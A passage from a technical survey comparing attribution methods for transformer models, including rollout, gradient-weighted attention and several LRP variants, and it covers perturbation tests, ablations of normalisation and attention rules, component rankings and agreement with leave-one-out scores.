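The intervals for MACS and AttnLRP overlap on both measures, so the test does not show which is better. AtMan, which reduces the attention to a token and records the effect on the output, scored worse than rollout.

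Lan and colleagues removed a token by preventing every position from attending to it. Attention is the only route by which one token's content can reach another position, so this removes the token's whole influence. It also leaves the other tokens in their original positions. The procedure is therefore fair to both methods, even though one of them consists of attention weights.

The task is a more serious limitation. To answer these questions, the model mostly has to find a short passage and reproduce it, so strong attention to that passage is a good sign of what it used. Evidence for the sentiment of a long review is more scattered. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) makes this distinction in a test on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, where every rival to its own propagation method did much worse on IMDb reviews. It measures faithfulness as the difference between a higher-is-better score and a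 lower-is-better one. For Rollout, the difference was 28.85 on SQuAD, 7.14 on IMDb and 2.46 on a set of factual prompts. These results are only roughly comparable across datasets, but the pattern suggests that attention-only methods get their best scores on questions whose answers are in the text.

Rollout has a positive total on IMDb but a negative score on LLaMA 2, so it is not worse than random in every setting. The two tests used different models and different ways of masking input.

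### Results that depend on one dataset

In 2026, Huang and Chan compared attention with gradient-based methods using the soft tests, which randomly keep or remove words with probabilities taken from the words' scores. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three classification and two text-generation datasets.

Huang and Chan's results show how much the correction for unequal removal matters. In the uncorrected sufficiency test on IMDb with Llama, random scores achieved 0.132, second only to the 0.138 of Grad-ELLM, their own gradient-weighted method, and well above the 0.087 of the plain gradient. On average, the random scores kept 80 words, Grad-ELLM kept 62, and the plain gradient kept 21.

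After the correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model it averaged 0.919, compared with 0.887 for DeepLIFT, an older method that carries differences from a baseline input back through the network, and 0.768 for raw attention. This lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ dominates the average because its scores run from about 1.6 to 2.4, while those on the other four datasets stay below 0.82. Without BoolQ, the averages are 0.567 for raw attention, 0.552 for DeepLIFT and 0.550 for Grad-ELLM.

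On the second model, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.520, barely above DeepLIFT's 0.517 and not far above the 0.499 for random scores. On SST-2, random scores beat every real method. The corrected test removes one source of unfairness, but in these cases it hardly distinguishes the methods' explanations from random scores.

The methods ranked differently on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM averaged 0.487 and 0.454 on the two models, slightly below raw attention's 0.493 and 0.461. No method led clearly, though all averaged higher than random scores. Most beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan did not include LRP, so their results are evidence about whether gradients improve attention, but not about whether tracing the whole network improves it further.

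### LRP against LRP

Other recent work compares whole-network methods only with each other. In 2025, Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP, which adds relevance for position, against AttnLRP. On LLaMA 2 with IMDB reviews, PA-LRP raised the area under the activation curve from 0.779 to 0.796. On LLaMA 3-8B, without training for the task, it raised the area from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for predicting the next word. These gains are small compared with the differences between rollout and LRP.

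Bakish and colleagues slightly overstate their results for PA-LRP. They state that it beats AttnLRP on every measure for the three fine-tuned language models, but AttnLRP has the lower pruning error on Tiny-LLaMA (4.030 versus 4.082). They also credit PA-LRP with a 51% reduction in error on the same model when words are restored, but that figure is for a variant that uses only positional relevance. PA-LRP itself reduced the error by 39%, from 8.065 to 4.915.

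On three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, PA-LRP scored worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons when the most relevant patches were perturbed first. It scored better in all six when the least relevant patches were perturbed first. PA-LRP also did better on the difference between the two scores, with a larger area between the curves in all six cases, by 1.5 to 5.5 points.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses AttnLRP to diagnose language models' mistakes and proposes no new attribution method. It compares AttnLRP with CP-LRP and the plain gradient on 60 failures from benchmarks of instruction following, programming, mathematics and agent tasks. The two versions of LRP performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the gradient. The large gap between them on Wikipedia in 2024 therefore does not occur in every use of language models.

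### Genes as tokens

The most useful recent test of attention-only against whole-network methods is in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*. In it, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) explain how transformers identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Before choosing a method, they compared several on three models. Two are language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, adapted to read a cell as a list of gene names ordered from most to least active. The third, scGPT, is an encoder whose tokens combine a gene's name with its activity.

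| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Input×Gradient | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

The scores combine the two removal orders, and higher is better. Both versions of LRP beat rollout by a wide margin on every model. Rollout was no better than random on the two language models, but it beat random on scGPT. Its results on ordinary text and images were similar, where it also did better on a model without left-to-right attention.

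The first version of LRP, which uses CP-LRP's rule for attention, won on Gemma2-2B, and AttnLRP won on the other two models, so neither treatment of attention weights was consistently better. Integrated Gradients almost matched LRP on one model and did much worse than random on another, so a developer could not have predicted its result on scGPT from its result on Pythia-410M.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not invent either version of LRP, so they had less reason than most to favour it. But the first author had earlier adapted LRP to a different architecture and works at the Technical University of Berlin, as do several of the researchers who developed CP-LRP. The comparison also leaves out gradient-weighted attention, which was the strongest rival to LRP on LLaMA 2 in 2024.

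### Attributing reasoning steps

Researchers studying reasoning models often want to know which earlier step led to a later one. Wei and colleagues compared their method, AttriCoT, with masking sentences and with asking a language model to name the important steps. They tested four Qwen and DeepSeek models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. AttriCoT deletes one step at a time, records the change in the probability of each later step and fits a linear model to the changes.

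On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's area under the perturbation curve was up to 15–30% larger than sentence masking's, depending on the model, and up to 70–165% larger than prompting's. AttriCoT has an advantage in this test because it computes its scores by deleting steps, which is also how the test evaluates them. A method that predicts the effect of deletion is still useful, but the result is little evidence about attention-based and whole-network methods, since neither was among the main alternatives tested.

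*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also studies models that write out their reasoning. It adds a graph to each of five existing attribution methods and tests them by replacing sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens. Adding the graph improved the score in all 40 comparisons, which cover every combination of the five methods, two models (Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B), two datasets and two measures. The comparisons share much of their data, so they are not 40 independent confirmations. The results show that adding a graph helps, but they do not establish which family of methods to add it to.

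### How far the scores support a ranking

Few of these comparisons include all three families, and most come from researchers who were introducing a method of their own.

| Comparison | Attention-only | Gradient-weighted attention | LRP | New method in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Early rules | Gradient-weighted attention |
| Ali and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | CP-LRP |
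| Achtibat and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | AttnLRP |
| Bakish and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | Yes | PA-LRP |
| Lan and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | MACS |
| Huang and Chan, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Grad-ELLM |
| *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Its own propagation method |
| *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, 2026 | No | No | Yes | None |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | None |

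In the seven comparisons that included a new method, the new method usually came first, though MACS only tied with AttnLRP and Grad-ELLM led on only one of two measures. The tests may still be fair, because researchers seldom publish a method that loses. But a first place in the paper that introduces a method is weaker evidence than the same result from someone who only wants to use it. The two comparisons without a new method both favour LRP, one over the plain gradient and the other over rollout. Even Chefer and Wolf, who concluded in 2021 that LRP was unnecessary, co-wrote the 2025 PA-LRP paper, which treats AttnLRP as the method to beat.

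Unequal tuning can produce score differences as large as those between families of methods. The γ-rule more than doubled CP-LRP's score on ViT, so a comparison that used the ε-rule for CP-LRP and the γ-rule for another method would be misleading. Achtibat and colleagues reduced this problem by also tuning AtMan, SmoothGrad and the rollout methods. Huang and Chan used default settings for most competing methods and 16 steps for Integrated Gradients, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. More steps might have improved Integrated Gradients' score.

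Comparing only rollout with AttnLRP exaggerates the benefit of tracing the whole network. On Wikipedia, AttnLRP improves on rollout by 14.42 points, but gradient-weighted rollout, which still takes its final scores from attention maps, achieves 13.28 points (92%) of that improvement. The share is 72% on IMDB and 26% on ViT. In Ali and colleagues' activation tests on the seven text datasets, gradient-weighted attention achieved 40% to 67% of CP-LRP's improvement over rollout.

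On text, much of LRP's advantage over rollout comes from information that a gradient can add to the attention maps, such as the class being explained and the effect of the value vectors. The smaller remainder depends on the propagation rules. On ViT, most of the difference remained after gradient weighting, and much of it came from the γ-rule.

Evidence is scarcest for newer language models. None of the 2025 and 2026 comparisons in the table includes both gradient-weighted attention and LRP, so the 2024 comparison with the closest results has not been repeated on Llama 3 or its successors. A useful test would compare MACS, gradient-weighted attention and AttnLRP on the same model, with the same tuning effort, using tasks with both concentrated and scattered evidence.

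## Which parts of the network an explanation most needs

Unlike rollout, a whole-network method includes the value vectors, follows the MLPs, explains a chosen class and applies a particular rule at each operation. A better score in a perturbation test could come from any combination of these differences. Ablations can separate them by changing one rule, path or layer at a time and repeating the test.

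An ablation can either remove a component from the explanation or keep it and change how relevance passes through it. The distinction matters because Input×Gradient scored close to a random ranking on LLaMA 2 even though it covers every operation in the network.

### Normalisation

Ali and colleagues started from Input×Gradient and treated only the attention weights as constants, then only the normalisation divisors, and then both, which gives CP-LRP. The table shows some of their results. Higher scores are better in the activation test, and lower scores are better in the pruning test.

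| Dataset and test | Input×Gradient | Attention rule only | Normalisation rule only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, activation | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB, activation | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Emotions in tweets, activation | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Molecules, activation | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| SST-2, pruning | 2.10 | 2.02 | 1.78 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment in dialogue, pruning | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.48 |

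The normalisation rule alone beat the attention rule alone on all nine datasets in both tests. In the activation test, it produced 79% to 98% of the improvement that the two rules produced together. The attention rule alone made the ranking slightly worse on two datasets in the activation test and on three in the pruning test.

Adding the attention rule to the normalisation rule improved all 18 results. On SST-2, the attention rule lowered the pruning error by 0.08 on its own and by 0.22 when added to the normalisation rule. This is probably because relevance passes through both operations in every block, so an uncorrected normalisation can distort the relevance that the attention rule has improved. Some differences, such as 0.907 against 0.908, are too small to interpret without error estimates.

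The normalisation rule improves the ranking by ignoring each entry's effect on the divisor, which Input×Gradient already includes, so these results do not mean that an explanation needs more information about normalisation. The size of the gain also doesn't follow from how badly conservation fails. On the digit graphs, the sums of Input×Gradient's scores were almost anticorrelated with the network's output, but the normalisation rule raised the activation score only from 0.942 to 0.947.

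### Noise in vision transformers

On ViT, the largest effect in Achtibat and colleagues' tests came from switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule, which closed 96% of the gap between its score and AttnLRP's.

The γ-rule acts in the convolutional and MLP layers, so this is evidence that the linear layers outside attention need careful treatment in a vision transformer. SmoothGrad, which tries to average the noise away, did less well, scoring −0.04, about the same as a random ranking.

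### Leaving out the first layers

Another way to avoid noise is to stop before the explanation reaches the input. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found that DecompX produces noisy maps of vision transformers when it starts from the first layers. Starting later improved the maps, but the best layer was hard to choose. They therefore calculate a separate map from each layer in the second half of the network and add the maps together:

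$$\text{SkipPLUS} = \sum_{\ell=m}^{L-1} A_\ell\big(x^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad m = \lceil L/2 \rceil.$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, which are numbered from 0, $x^{(\ell)}$ denotes the vectors entering layer $\ell$, and $A_\ell$ is the attribution of the output to those vectors. A 12-layer network gives six maps.

Mehri and colleagues tested the method on three models: EVA Large, a base-size ViT with patches 8 pixels wide, and a ViT trained on bone X-rays. They removed patches outright and kept the position encodings of the rest. DecompX with SkipPLUS beat every other method in their main comparison, including the original DecompX and gradient-weighted attention, except in the insertion tests on EVA Large, where a combination of attention and Input×Gradient did best.

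An explanation that left out half the network therefore beat one that covered all of it. But the experiment both skipped layers and added up the maps from the rest. Adding up the maps from every layer, including the first ones, also improved DecompX, so some of the gain comes from the summation. When Mehri and colleagues dropped the early layers one by one, the first and middle layers stood out as starting points.

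Skipping layers also introduces an error, because by the middle of the network each position holds content from several patches, and SkipPLUS attributes all of it to the patch at that position. The good scores suggest that this error harms the explanations less than the noise from the early layers does, at least in these three models. Mehri and colleagues leave text models to future work.

SkipPLUS and the γ-rule may address the same problem. DecompX is almost equivalent to CP-LRP, whose attribution maps for ViT are noisy without the γ-rule. The main comparison in *SkipPLUS* does not include LRP, so it cannot show which of the two works better.

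Information can also be lost when a method combines the layers. GlobEnc and ALTI (the basis of ALTI-Logit) describe each layer in more detail than attention weights do, but then multiply the layers together as rollout does. ALTI also sets negative values to zero, and a single zero removes a whole path from the product. On the base-size ViT, ALTI's maps were almost entirely zero and scored worse than random maps, although it was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc had the same problem on EVA Large but not on the base-size ViT.

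### Residual paths and the MLP

Kobayashi and colleagues extended their analysis of vector lengths beyond attention in two later studies. In 2021 they added the residual path and normalisation, and found that in masked language models such as BERT, mixing between tokens affected each token's vector less than attention maps had suggested. This supports the objection that rollout gives too little weight to the residual path.

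A 2023 follow-up analysis also covered the MLP, which emphasised particular combinations of words. The residual path and normalisation around the MLP tended to cancel its effects, so an analysis that includes the MLP without them could exaggerate its influence.

The experiments in *GlobEnc* support the same conclusion, since adding almost every component of a BERT block brought the attributions closer to gradient-based scores. Agreement with another attribution method is weaker evidence than a perturbation test, because both methods could be wrong.

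Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, separate attention from the MLP within each layer of BERT. They apply Integrated Gradients first to the attention heads and then to the rest of the layer, and compare the combined result with Integrated Gradients applied to the whole layer. On 1,700 sentences, switching between the two best MLP baselines changed the distance between the two calculations by at most about 0.001. Among their best configurations, changing the attention baseline changed that distance by 0.007 to 0.025.

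This result doesn't show that the MLP hardly matters. Suzuki and colleagues' "MLP step" also includes the residual addition and both normalisations. The step works on one token at a time, so its result is used only to weight the 12 heads against each other. In addition, the experiment removes no input and only checks whether two calculations agree.

There is less evidence about the MLP than about normalisation. Ali and colleagues treated the MLP the same way throughout their ablation, and the γ-rule changes how relevance passes through the MLP without removing the MLP from the explanation.

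### Content and control

Attention and gated MLPs both multiply content by a factor that controls how much of it passes. In attention, the values carry the content, while the queries and keys set the weights. In a gated MLP, one branch carries the content and the other is the gate. CP-LRP gives the attention weights no relevance, whereas AttnLRP gives them half.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* covers the range between these choices. Its method, LTP, traces the score of a chosen word backwards through the network much as AttnLRP does, but with adjustable shares for content and control. The researchers varied these shares on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct in two tasks. One task was to rank the words of IMDb reviews. The other was to rank the model's attention heads and MLP neurons on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and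 John gave a book to" with "Mary".

| Shares that vary | Words: control only | Words: equal | Words: content only | Components: control only | Components: equal | Components: content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 6.54 | 38.26 | 27.44 | 84.10 | 87.74 | 30.04 |
| Attention | 6.78 | 38.26 | 28.37 | 54.07 | 87.74 | 29.14 |
| MLP | 32.42 | 38.26 | 26.15 | 144.35 | 87.74 | 45.04 |

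Each score is the output that remains when the test keeps only the top-ranked parts, minus the output that remains when it removes them, so a higher score is better.

The value vectors mattered most for ranking words. Ignoring them reduced the score from 38.26 to 6.78, while ignoring the queries and keys reduced it to 28.37. A method that holds attention weights constant would therefore keep about three quarters of the score. In the MLP, using either branch alone kept at least two thirds of the score.

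Control mattered more than content for ranking components. Content alone scored 30.04, control alone scored 84.10, and giving the gate 90% of the MLP's relevance raised the score to 153.37. A rule that works well for mapping relevance across words can therefore work poorly for finding important neurons.

These figures come from single runs. They are comparable only within this experiment, because the setting with equal shares scores 38.26 here but 30.17 in the main comparison on the same model and dataset.

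Achtibat and colleagues explained two other models' correct answers to SQuAD questions and counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the answer marked in the text.

| Method | Mixtral 8x7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP beat CP-LRP by 46 percentage points on Mixtral and by 3 on Flan-T5. (Achtibat and colleagues report these gaps as 46% and 3%, but the first is a relative improvement of 92%.) They attribute the larger gap to Mixtral's gated MLPs and its expert layers, in which a softmax helps select which of several MLPs process each token. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison in the table could not establish this explanation alone. To support it, they also ran an ablation of the model's components.

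Gradient-weighted rollout found the answer in 91% of cases on Mixtral without sending relevance through the gates to the input, so tracing the gates is not necessary for this task. Checking whether a method finds the marked answer tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because the model may not have relied on that answer.

### Relevance for position

Bakish and colleagues tested a variant of PA-LRP that scores each token only by the relevance of its position encoding and ignores the token's own embedding. The variant did surprisingly well, scoring 0.771 in the activation test on LLaMA 2 with IMDB reviews, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP and 0.796 for the full method. On multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B, it beat AttnLRP, 0.374 to 0.365.

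The position-only variant had a worse activation score than AttnLRP in four of five combinations of model and task, but it had a lower squared error in all five when the test restored words in order of relevance.

The variant's name is somewhat misleading for these models because they use rotary encoding. If a model attends to "superb" because of its meaning, the rotation at that position still gets half of the key's relevance. The variant therefore measures how much each token influenced attention, whether through its meaning or its position. Its success is stronger evidence that query and key relevance is informative than that word order matters.

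PA-LRP's performance also depends on how it adds up the scores. It keeps a separate positional score for each layer and adds only the positive contributions, so negative ones in the last layers cannot cancel positive ones from earlier layers. Without this step, its activation score on LLaMA 2 fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's. Adding a missing path can therefore make an explanation worse if the method combines the scores badly.

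### Ranking heads and neurons

A component test applies the perturbation procedure to the network itself. The tester switches off attention heads and MLP neurons in ranked order, or keeps only the top-ranked ones, and records the probability of the correct word.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares LTP with two simple rankings by activation size, one of heads and one of neurons. The table gives the combined scores on factual prompts and on IOI, where a random ranking scores between 3 and 9. Scores can exceed 100 because switching off components that oppose the correct word raises its probability above the original.

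| Model | Facts: heads | Facts: neurons | Facts: LTP | IOI: heads | IOI: neurons | IOI: LTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 93 | 27 | 124 | 93 | 27 | 87 |
| Llama 2-7B | 90 | 27 | 136 | 91 | 22 | 127 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 29 | 104 | 82 | 28 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 47 | 188 | 76 | 28 | 127 |

The ranking of heads beat the ranking of neurons in all eight comparisons, but this does not show that the MLPs are dispensable. On factual prompts with Llama 3.1, removing the most active neurons first degraded the prediction faster than removing the most active heads first (0.37 against 0.66, where lower is better). The heads did better when the test kept only the top-ranked components, scoring 93.43. The neurons scored 27.58, about the same as a random ranking (27.55).

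The prediction therefore depends on MLP neurons, but the most active ones cannot reproduce it on their own. Only attention can move information from earlier words to the position that produces the answer. A head is also a much larger unit than a neuron, since Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total but about 14,000 neurons in each MLP.

LTP ranks heads and neurons together and accounts for their effects on later layers. It beat the simple ranking of heads in six of the eight comparisons, and lost on IOI with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. On Llama 3.1 it found the necessary components sooner, raising the probability above 140% of its original value, but the curve fell as the test restored components that opposed the answer. That fall reduces the area under the curve, even though LTP had ranked the opposing components low.

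The researchers also compared LTP with activation patching, which overwrites one component at a time and measures the change in the output. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 on IOI, the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and their top 20 heads had 14 in common. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 heads hardly affect the output and their order is mostly noise.

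### Findings that recur across models

CP-LRP's two rules together improved on Input×Gradient on all nine of Ali and colleagues' datasets, and on LLaMA 2 they raised the score for Wikipedia text from 0.18 to 7.85. On Mixtral, however, CP-LRP did slightly worse than Input×Gradient. The evidence for the normalisation rule's separate advantage comes only from Ali and colleagues' models, so the advantage may not be as large in current language models.

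The evidence for noise in vision transformers is stronger, because two groups found it with different methods and reduced it in different ways. Achtibat and colleagues also found considerable background noise for text, in the maps that gradient-weighted rollout produced for SQuAD questions, but they tested the γ-rule only on vision transformers.

The value of tracing queries and keys seems to depend on the model and the task. Assigning relevance to the attention weights helped on LLaMA 2, on Mixtral and in the experiments with LTP's shares. But CP-LRP, which assigns them none, did about as well as AttnLRP at diagnosing language models' mistakes, and its rule for attention performed best on Gemma2-2B in the test with genes.

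LTP's advantage in ranking words on Llama 3.1 also does not always hold on other models. On Llama 2, the average of the last token's attention weights scored higher than LTP on IMDb reviews (31.85 to 26.32). On Qwen3, a forward decomposition called DePass scored higher than LTP on factual prompts (20.50 to 15.83), although DePass had scored −15.84 on IMDb reviews with Llama 3.1, far worse than a random ranking.

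A developer can check some of this on a new model by repeating Ali and colleagues' ablation. Their four versions of Input×Gradient differ only in which quantities the code detaches from the gradient, so the ablation takes a few lines of code and one perturbation test per version.

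## When other tests rank the methods differently

AttnLRP has the strongest record in perturbation tests, but those tests use only an attribution's ranking of the input tokens. Other tests compare the scores with the effect of removing each token on its own, or check whether a method picks out the parts of the input that researchers think contain the evidence. Some measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. These tests sometimes put a different method first, usually because of what each test assumes.

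### Agreement with leave-one-out

In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, Weiqiu You and colleagues compared attributions with leave-one-out scores on two BERT sentiment classifiers. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's score, and correlated these changes with each method's attributions. They also removed tokens cumulatively in both orders.

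| Method | SST: correlation | SST: area between the curves | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, AttnLRP narrowly won the perturbation test, but CP-LRP agreed much better with leave-one-out. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in perturbation tests, but in their IMDB results CP-LRP led in both removal orders. Both versions of LRP beat rollout on every measure in the table, so the disagreement is only about which whole-network method is better.

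To find which layers caused the difference, You and colleagues replaced AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, changing the last three layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.38, and changing the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for changing all 12. Changing the first six gave only 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The pattern was different on IMDB, where changing the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20 and changing the first seven raised it to 0.30.

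The layer experiment also suggests that AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 in the SST perturbation test means little. With CP-LRP's rule in every layer except the first, the area between the curves was 0.98. Using it in the first layer as well reduced the area by 0.19, to 0.79.

A single attention step suggests one way in which the softmax rule can disagree with leave-one-out. Let each value be a single number $v_j$, and let the output be the average $o = \sum_j A_j v_j$. If the tester masks token $j$, the remaining weights grow until they sum to one again. The leave-one-out score, and the relevance that AttnLRP sends to the token's key, are then

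$$\text{LOO}_j = \frac{A_j (v_j - o)}{1 - A_j}, \qquad R(k_j) = \frac{s_j}{4}\, A_j (v_j - o).$$

Leave-one-out and AttnLRP scores both contain $A_j(v_j - o)$, but AttnLRP multiplies it by the dot product $s_j$, which can be negative. In the earlier example, "superb" and "film" have weights of about 0.8 and 0.2, values of 4 and −1, and dot products of 2.4 and 1.0. Leave-one-out scores them 4 and −1, while AttnLRP scores them 2.08 and −0.30, counting values and keys. AttnLRP's scores also change when both dot products shift by the same amount. Subtracting 3 from each changes its score for "film" to +0.30, but the leave-one-out scores stay the same, as do CP-LRP's scores of 3.2 and −0.2.

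### The same function written in two ways

AttnLRP's scores can also depend on the order in which a program multiplies numbers. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, AttnLRP's halving rule assigns 12 to the 4 and 12 to the product of 2 and 3, which is then split into 6 for each. If the program multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 instead of 6.

| Attribution | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
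|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving rule, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving rule, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The halving rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attribution. Leave-one-out satisfies it because setting any factor to zero removes the whole output, no matter how the program groups the product. But its scores add up to three times the output, so it violates conservation. Integrated Gradients satisfies both requirements here.

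You et al. confirmed the problem with two small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. The networks shared weights and had no softmax, so one could compute $(QK^\top)V$ and the other $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but correlations of only 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated Gradients produced identical maps for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so implementation invariance does not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

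A standard transformer applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this regrouping. The experiment therefore shows that the rule is flawed, but it does not show how much the flaw distorts explanations of BERT or Llama.

### Whether leave-one-out should be the reference

Leave-one-out depends only on the model's outputs and is easy to understand, but it misses redundant evidence. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that removing one cause at a time systematically overlooks causes that are each sufficient on their own, and that such redundancy is very common in neural networks. As evidence, it cites work that removes many of a network's weights without a significant loss of performance. The argument mainly concerns components inside networks, but it applies equally to words. If either "superb" or "moving" is enough for a positive label, leave-one-out gives both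 words a score of zero.

It has the opposite problem when inputs interact, because it credits each input with the whole joint effect. Each factor in the product above receives the full 24, and "not" and "bad" each receive full credit in a phrase where they only matter together.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, provide a way to describe the choice of reference. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when someone uses an attribution $\Phi$ to predict how a change $I$ in the input affects the output:

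$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the tester includes. If every change removes one part of the input, the best attribution is leave-one-out. Shapley values are best for a particular mixture of larger removals, and the plain gradient is best for very small changes. (For leave-one-out and Shapley values, $\Phi$ must first be multiplied by the input.)

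Suppose the review with "superb" and "moving" scores 5 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each word 0, which is correct for deleting either word alone but off by 5 for deleting both. Giving each word 2.5 is off by 2.5 for deleting either word alone but correct for deleting both. Neither attribution is the true importance of the words, since leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one word, while the 2.5 scores split the effect of deleting both.

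The IMDB results fit this explanation. Leave-one-out's ranking had an area between the curves of 3.14, about half that of either version of LRP. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so deleting one word may reveal little about the effect of deleting many. Part of the gap may also arise because You and colleagues calculated leave-one-out for single tokens but removed IMDB text in blocks of 16. They acknowledge that masking can make the input unlike the training data, which would affect both leave-one-out and the curves.

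CP-LRP's higher correlation on SST is therefore a reason to prefer it for predicting how much removing a particular word would lower a short text's classification score. The correlation is weaker evidence about which method finds all the words that support a prediction.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Some researchers choose tasks where they can say beforehand where the evidence should be. Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement, with about 28,500 Wikipedia sentences for each model. The model chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Each method then explained the difference between the two forms' scores, and a good explanation should highlight the subject.

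Every sentence also had one to four nouns of the opposite grammatical number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets". The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
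| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

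AttnLRP clearly performed best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it came third, behind ALTI-Logit and the version of LRP that uses CP-LRP's attention rule. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the two models have most component types in common. On BERT, AttnLRP beat the constant-weight version in one test, but CP-LRP did better in a leave-one-out test on SST. These tests used different tasks, so a method's rank may depend on the task as well as the model.

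The test assumes that the model takes the verb's number from the subject. The nouns of opposite number make this assumption more credible, because a model that copied the number of the nearest noun would often choose the wrong verb. But other words can also indicate the number. In "these keys", "these" is plural too, and BERT's input also includes the words after the verb, which might include "themselves". An attribution that highlighted such a word could be faithful and still score lower.

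Choosing a scoring rule involves assumptions too. One of the four measures required positive scores for the subject and zero or negative scores for everything else. Input×Gradient did best, with 0.50 to 0.61, but random scores also achieved 0.50, and both versions of LRP did worse than random. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption about signs was wrong.

Even the answers a benchmark treats as correct can contain errors. An earlier benchmark marked the first subject in each sentence, which was not always the subject of the relevant verb. On a measure based on the rank of the subject, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones. The new benchmark identifies subjects with an automatic parser, so some mistakes probably remain. It does not include rollout or gradient-weighted attention, so it cannot compare the attention-based and whole-network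 families.

### Finding the answer to a question

The SQuAD test by Achtibat and colleagues does include those families. AttnLRP and gradient-weighted rollout placed their top token inside the marked answer in over 90% of cases on Mixtral and Flan-T5. Plain rollout did so in 5% and 2% of cases, compared with 3% for random scores.

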